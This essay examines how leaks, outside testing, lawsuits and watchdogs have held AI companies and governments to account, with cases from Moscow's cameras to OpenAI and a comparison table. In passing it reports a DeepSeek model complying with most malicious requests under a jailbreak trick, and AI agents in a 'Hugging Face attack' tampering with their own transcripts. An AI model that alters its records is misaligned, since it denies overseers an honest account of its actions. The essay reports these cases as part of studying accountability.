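Washington and Beijing are competing over AI, and some of the people testing models work for one side. In September 2025 the US government's centre for testing AI reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the evaluation showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The measurement can be right even if his motive was commercial, and others can repeat it. But an earlier test by Cisco suggests that the choice of models to compare matters a great deal. DeepSeek's R1 failed to block any of 50 harmful prompts, while an open model from the American company Meta failed to block 96% of them.

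Government money also pays for much of the reporting on China. Radio Free Asia, which reported the deletion of Lao's post in 2022, gets its budget from the US Congress. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that has mapped camps in Xinjiang from satellite images, has received money from Australia's defence department and the US State Department. Chinese officials cite this funding when they reject the institute's work. The funding is a reason to ask which countries these organisations do not investigate, but it does not change what the satellite images show. It also leaves their work vulnerable to budget cuts. In 2025 the Trump administration froze or cut the American money, and the institute stopped some of its China research while Radio Free Asia suspended its news service. Human Rights Watch, by contrast, accepts no government money.

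A more serious weakness is that people inside China cannot safely respond to foreign reports. Beijing's spokespeople can deny a report, but a Chinese engineer who knows that an app was only a prototype, or was far worse than the report describes, cannot correct it in public without risk. Foreign researchers therefore miss corrections like the one Amazon's Matt Wood gave Buolamwini when he pointed out that she had tested an old version of its software. Most Chinese readers never see the reports because the authorities block the sites that carry them.

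Sources face the greatest danger. Asiye Abdulaheb, a Uyghur woman living in the Netherlands, said in December 2019 that she had helped to pass on the secret documents about the camps. She had received threats, and Chinese security officers had questioned her former husband when he travelled to Dubai. She gave her name because she thought publicity would protect her. Reverse engineering and model testing do not require sources like her, which is a good reason to prefer them where they can answer the question.

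### Moscow's cameras

When Moscow started using face recognition widely, Russians could still investigate the system and challenge it in court. The city began connecting its street cameras to software from the Russian company NtechLab in 2017. In December 2019 the journalist Andrei Kaganskikh reported that people with access to the system were selling searches of it on the black market. The following year Anna Kuznetsova, a volunteer for the digital rights group Roskomsvoboda, paid 16,000 roubles, then about $200, to someone who advertised on Telegram. She sent a photograph of herself and got back a list of places where cameras had recorded her or people who looked like her.

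Courts rejected two lawsuits over the cameras. Alyona Popova, an activist whom police had fined for a one-woman protest outside parliament, sued in 2019 to stop the cameras from using face recognition. The city argued that images were not biometric data unless someone linked them to a name, and a judge dismissed her case. In March 2020 another court rejected a second suit, about the filming of people entering a protest rally.

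Nikolay Glukhin's case got further because police had used the technology to find him specifically. In August 2019 he rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found a picture of this on Telegram and arrested him in the metro a week later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €280, for demonstrating with an object without notifying the authorities. He complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which enforces the European Convention on Human Rights and had jurisdiction over Russia's actions before 16 September 2022.

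Glukhin could not prove how the police had found him, because Russian law did not require them to record their use of face recognition or notify the people they identified. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (July 2023), the European Court of Human Rights accepted his account because officers had mentioned the cameras when they arrested him, nothing else explained how they had found him so quickly, and the government did not deny it. The court held unanimously that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. It said police may use face recognition against crime, but only under detailed rules with strong safeguards, and that using it to catch a peaceful protester was "incompatible with the ideals and values of a democratic society". It awarded him €9,800 in damages and €6,400 in costs.

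Russia has not changed its practice. A law of June 2022 bars its authorities from carrying out any judgment of the court that became final after 15 March of that year, so Glukhin had little prospect of being paid. Before the judgment, Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 court cases and found that the cameras had helped police arrest hundreds of protesters. After the funeral of opposition leader Alexei Navalny in March 2024, police traced and detained some of the mourners, apparently with the same cameras. By then Popova had left the country, and the government had labelled Roskomsvoboda and OVD-Info, a group that records political arrests, "foreign agents", a status that brings constant reporting duties and the threat of prosecution.

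Sixteen days after the judgment, the EU imposed sanctions on NtechLab and another supplier, Tevian, for their part in the arrests. Sanctions take longer than that to prepare, so earlier reporting is a more likely cause than the judgment. The judgment matters more in the 46 countries that still belong to the Council of Europe, which must obey the court. In March 2025, Hungary allowed its police to use face recognition to identify people who attended banned Pride marches, and rights groups relied on Glukhin's case to argue that the law was illegal.

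## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Nikolay Glukhin won his case at the European Court of Human Rights, but Moscow kept using facial recognition cameras against protesters. OpenAI dropped its exit terms for departing employees six days after a reporter described them, without a court having ruled against it.

The table compares the main cases. "Who could compel" lists bodies with the legal power to force a change, whether or not they used it.

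| Case | Who found out | Source | Who could compel | What changed | Did it last? | Cost to the finder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallout in baby teeth | St. Louis scientists and volunteers | Own measurements | US Senate | Helped the case for the 1963 test treaty | Yes | Volunteers' time |
| Sentinel missile defence | Physicists, residents | Calculation, published figures | Congress | Sites moved; 1972 treaty limit | Until 2002 | Holidays, hundreds of dollars each |
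| NSA phone records | Edward Snowden | Leaked documents | Courts, Congress | End of bulk collection | Yes | Criminal charges, exile |
| Instagram and teenagers | Frances Haugen | Leaked documents | State attorneys general | No Instagram for under-13s; 2026 settlement | Yes; settlement too recent | Attacks on her credibility |
| OpenAI's exit agreements | Former staff, Vox | Leaked documents | Nobody | End of the standard non-disparagement clause | So far | Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million |
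| Meta's chatbot rules | Reuters | Leaked document | Attorneys general, FTC | Passages on romance with children deleted | Unknown; new rules are secret | None known |
| ChatGPT and Adam Raine | His parents | Lawsuit | Courts, California legislature | Parental controls | Yes; alerts become law in California in 2027 | Dispute in court over their son's conduct |
| Tumbler Ridge | The Wall Street Journal | Reporting on an internal debate | Canadian governments | Promise to report credible threats | Outsiders cannot tell | None known |
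| Errors in face analysis | Joy Buolamwini, Timnit Gebru | Public testing | Nobody | Lower error rates | Yes, at the 2018 retest | Amazon's criticism of the second study |
| Face recognition for police | ACLU, researchers | Public testing | Congress | Limits on sales by Amazon, IBM and Microsoft | Partly | None known |
| Clearview AI | Kashmir Hill, a nonprofit researcher | Public records, police officers | Illinois court | Ban on most private sales | Yes, but government sales continue | Company noticed searches for Hill's face |
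| Microsoft and Unit 8200 | The Guardian, +972, Local Call | Leaked documents, interviews | Nobody | Some services cut off | Yes, but the unit moved its data | None known; four protesting staff dismissed |
| OpenAI's restructuring | Nonprofits, former staff | Press reports, public documents | Two attorneys general | Nonprofit kept control | So far, with gaps | Subpoenas, trouble getting insurance |
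| Grok's sexualised images | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Public posts | Regulators in several countries | Limits on the image tool | Partly | Lawsuit and deportation case over earlier work |
| Hugging Face attack | METR, Redwood Research | Granted access | States, by subpoena | Corrected account of the agents' motive | Too recent | Unpaid work, risk to future access |
| OpenAI's child-safety coalition | San Francisco Standard | Emails, interviews | Nobody | Two member groups resigned | Yes | None known |
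| EU code of practice | Nonprofits, academics | Seats in the drafting | European Commission | Protection for outside testers; weaker wording on discrimination | Since July 2025 | Staff time |
| Chinese delivery riders | Renwu magazine | Interviews | Chinese government | Rules on algorithms; end of lateness fines | Partly; points replaced fines | None known; police arrested a rider who organised others |
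| Moscow's cameras | Nikolay Glukhin, Roskomsvoboda | Lawsuit, purchased search | European Court of Human Rights | Nothing in Russia | Nothing to last | Fine; "foreign agent" label |

### Leaks, outside tests and granted access

Every organisation in the table whose documents leaked changed something, though sometimes only a little. Organisations find it hard to disown their own words, and leakers usually pick the worst pages. China was the exception, as its London embassy called the secret papers about the Xinjiang camps a fabrication.

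Anthropic had a milder experience in the autumn of 2026, after it privately circulated a draft federal AI bill that would have barred states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans or report incidents. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin reports that Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on state laws after the text leaked and drew heavy criticism. Wiblin, who openly advocates such pressure, complains that the promised changes still would not let a state halt a dangerous model.

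Outside tests worked best when customers could check the result and buy from someone else. Microsoft, IBM and Megvii improved their face analysis software within months of being tested. Amazon disputed similar findings about its own software and kept selling it to the police until the protests of 2020.

Invited investigators have brought about less change than leaks have. METR and Redwood Research found things about the Hugging Face attack that no leak had revealed, such as the agents' tampering with their own transcripts. But they had agreed not to judge OpenAI's safeguards, so their report includes little about what the company should do differently. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them, because a leaker chooses a document for the damage it will do, while invited investigators usually arrive after the scandal and have to report whatever they find.

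Access granted by the host worked better when the host had little to fear from the findings. The Soviet Union let in American seismologists, whose work undermined a claim made in Washington. An AI developer that invites evaluators in, by contrast, can be embarrassed by what they find. That probably explains why Geoffrey Hinton backed a letter setting conditions when Anthropic and OpenAI offered to admit evaluators in September 2026. *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (The News International, 2026) describes the conditions as detailed and demanding.

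### Regulators, customers and recruits

In most cases where a company changed although nobody could force it to, it needed people who could leave. OpenAI needed researchers, and the makers of face-analysis software needed customers. OpenAI also needed voters for its ballot measure on children and chatbots, which it dropped in February 2026. Two groups that had been ready to campaign against the measure welcomed the decision in a joint statement published by Fairplay (2026). Besides the fear of losing staff, Wiblin offers a kinder explanation, that many people inside AI companies want to do the right thing.

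Legal power mattered more when the change was expensive. OpenAI's nonprofit kept control of the business because two attorneys general could have sued. For years, Meta could have limited teenagers' use of its apps as strictly as the 2026 settlement requires, but it accepted those terms only during a trial. But a body with legal power may not use it. The SEC received Haugen's complaints in 2021 and had not announced a case three years later.

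Scrutiny of governments depended more on their own courts and legislatures, because governments don't have competitors in the way companies do. The NSA stopped collecting Americans' phone records in bulk after an appeals court ruled against it and Congress changed the law, whereas Russia ignored a foreign court. Chinese officials acted after Renwu's article, but they were already turning against the technology companies.

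### Which changes lasted

Companies' changes to products and wording have mostly lasted longer than their limits on sales. Meta never launched Instagram for children, and OpenAI has not brought back its old terms for departing employees. But IBM gave up general-purpose face recognition in 2020 and three years later won a British contract that included face matching. Clearview gave up most private customers and later signed new federal contracts.

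The exceptions suggest that the more important difference is whether keeping the change costs the company money. Companies don't profit from software that misreads dark-skinned women's faces, so they have no reason to undo the fix. Faster deliveries bring in money, and Chinese riders were still struggling with deadlines years after the platforms promised them extra minutes. Refusing a government customer also costs a company revenue every year.

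The comparison also favours the newer cases. Companies have had six years to weaken their promises about police sales, but little more than a year to weaken ChatGPT's parental controls. Amazon's pause on police face matching has gaps but remains in place.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

Reporters at large news organisations seldom suffered much for what they published. Insiders and small groups suffered far more, and researchers found a similar difference when they studied corporate fraud.

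Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined large US companies that shareholders sued between 1996 and 2004. They excluded cases that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million, which left 216 alleged frauds. They read about 800 news articles per case to learn who started the exposure. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal, not Sherron Watkins, the insider whom the press usually calls the whistleblower.

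Internal governance exposed 64 of the frauds, according to Business Ethics (2010). Of the other 152, employees exposed 17%, short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) 15%, and financial analysts 14%. The press and industry regulators exposed 13% each, auditors 11% and the SEC 7%. The press's share rises to 24% when cases are weighted by the fines and settlements that followed, so reporters seem to concentrate on the biggest frauds.

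Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Reporters who broke such stories did better, with 18% promoted within a year, compared with 10% of similar colleagues, though the group included only 17 reporters.

The prospect of a reward made a large difference to whether employees exposed fraud. Under the federal False Claims Act, someone who reports a fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills, and 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that a 2002 law protecting employees had any effect. These findings suggest that Senator Grassley's AI whistleblower bill, which offers protection without a reward, may do less to bring employees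 forward than the New York proposal to give informants a share of fines.

The results on auditors are relevant to the White House accord, under which AI developers hire their own auditors. Half the auditors who exposed a fraud lost that client within about a year, compared with about 15% of those whose client's fraud came out some other way. But auditors' share of exposures rose from 6% to 24% after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, when new standards gave them more responsibility for finding fraud.

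Some of these outsiders have no equivalent in AI yet. Short sellers and analysts mostly watch listed companies, and OpenAI is not yet one.

### When a local newspaper closes

Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022), in *When the local newspaper leaves town*, tested what happens when a watchdog disappears. They identified 33 closures of American daily newspapers and collected 26,450 violations of federal law, mostly workplace safety rules, at 10,647 factories, shops and other facilities of listed companies. They compared facilities near a closed paper with others in the same state that had not lost one, from three years before the closure to three years after. If, for example, penalties rose by 20% near the closed paper and by 5% elsewhere, they would attribute the 15-point difference to the closure.

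Violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%, which suggests that the violations became more serious. The effect was concentrated in counties that had only one paper. A failing local economy could have caused both the closures and the violations. To test this, the researchers looked at papers that closed because they had lost their advertising to the free website Craigslist, and found the same pattern. The penalty figure is uncertain because most facilities had no penalty in a given year, and percentage changes from zero are hard to measure. The study includes only detected violations, so if newspapers help officials find violations, the true increase was probably larger.

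American newspapers get about 60% of their revenue from advertising, some of it from the companies they cover. Heese and colleagues cite earlier research showing that local papers cover those companies too favorably. Their own results suggest that papers still restrain local companies despite this conflict of interest, which is some reassurance about publishers that take money from AI developers.

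### The failures nobody hears about

A list of famous cases makes scrutiny look more successful than it is, because leaks that no editor wants and audits that no company answers don't become famous. Wiblin is judging by the attempts that people remember when he calls the record of outside pressure on AI companies "pretty remarkable" for the modest effort involved.

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviews a broader sample: 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022 that audited AI systems or examined auditing itself, along with audits by journalists, law firms and others. It concludes that only some audits lead to the accountability the auditors want, and that audits which publicly name their targets tend to bring the most visible changes. It cites *Gender Shades*, which named its targets, as an academic audit that worked. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who helped run the follow-up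 test to *Gender Shades*, co-wrote *AI auditing*. Effects may take years to appear, so some of the newer studies could still have an influence.

Much wrongdoing never comes out. When Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, its clients had to find new auditors and came under extra scrutiny, which exposed more old frauds than came to light at other companies. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses this difference to estimate that only about a third of frauds come to light in normal times. The estimate ranges from 29% to 52% depending on the measure of fraud. No comparable event has let anyone estimate how many incidents at AI companies stay hidden.

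Some successes are invisible too. A company may correct a system after a reporter's first call, or decide against a reckless product because someone might write about it. Nobody can count those decisions, but they probably do not cancel out the bias, because an abandoned investigation leaves even less evidence than a cautious company does.

### Nobody elected the watchdogs

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, asked a court in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI unit from developing more advanced models. According to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, they rely on California's law against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity. Critics can fairly ask why four organisations that answer to donors should try to settle such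 a large question for everyone else.

The best reply to the objection that they are unelected is that they have only asked a court to act, and a judge will decide under a law that an elected legislature wrote and can change. The executives who decided to build the models were not elected either, and the industry spends heavily to influence elections.

That reply is weaker when watchdogs do not need an official to act. The Center for Countering Digital Hate urged advertisers to leave X, and no court examined its figures. Donors also influence which warnings watchdogs issue, even if every warning is accurate. Watchdogs can reduce both problems by naming their large funders and describing their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work.

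### False alarms and delays

*Private antitrust enforcement revisited* notes that economists who study competition law commonly expect private lawsuits to catch more violations but also to accuse more innocent companies. Watchdogs in AI have also made doubtful claims. Common Sense Media may have finished testing ChatGPT's parental alerts before the alerts started working, and Media Matters did not tell readers how it produced its screenshots of advertisements beside Nazi posts. False alarms take up engineers' time and can delay useful products.

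Evidence from other fields suggests that outsiders' complaints are no worse a guide to where problems lie than officials' own choices of what to inspect. *Private monitoring and public enforcement* (Maniloff and Kaffine, 2021) found that inspections of Colorado oil and gas wells prompted by a complaint were at least as likely to lead to official action as scheduled ones. In the fraud study, the share of weak lawsuits was lower in health care than elsewhere, although employees there could earn a reward.

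Residents in Colorado were better at reporting noise and smells than technical violations. Similarly, a parent can recognise a disturbing chat but can't tell when an AI agent has altered its own records. Specialists therefore need to check warnings about technical matters. Watchdogs can also send their findings to the company before publishing them, as Buolamwini and Gebru did. This delays publication by a few weeks, but it lets a company that has a good answer give it before the story spreads.

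### Inspectors that governments never hire

Governments get scrutiny by volunteers for free, so they may never build their own inspectorates. *Pollution abatement with limited enforcement power and citizen suits* (Langpap, 2007) models a regulator that can leave some enforcement to private lawsuits, and finds that the regulator relies on these lawsuits more as the penalties they can bring rise. *Private citizen suits and public enforcement* (Langpap and Shimshack, 2010) finds that, in practice, suits by American citizens against polluters led public agencies to monitor more but punish less.

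Maniloff and Kaffine found less reason to worry that complaints displace routine inspections. An inspector who handled a complaint did two fewer routine inspections that day, but there was no sign of a loss over a month or more. All this evidence comes from fields that already had inspectors, so it cannot show whether a government without them will hire any.

The Hugging Face case gives some grounds for optimism. California subpoenaed OpenAI a month after METR and Redwood Research published their findings, so free outside work did not stop the state from using its own powers. Critics also used the limits of that investigation to argue for a federal investigator.
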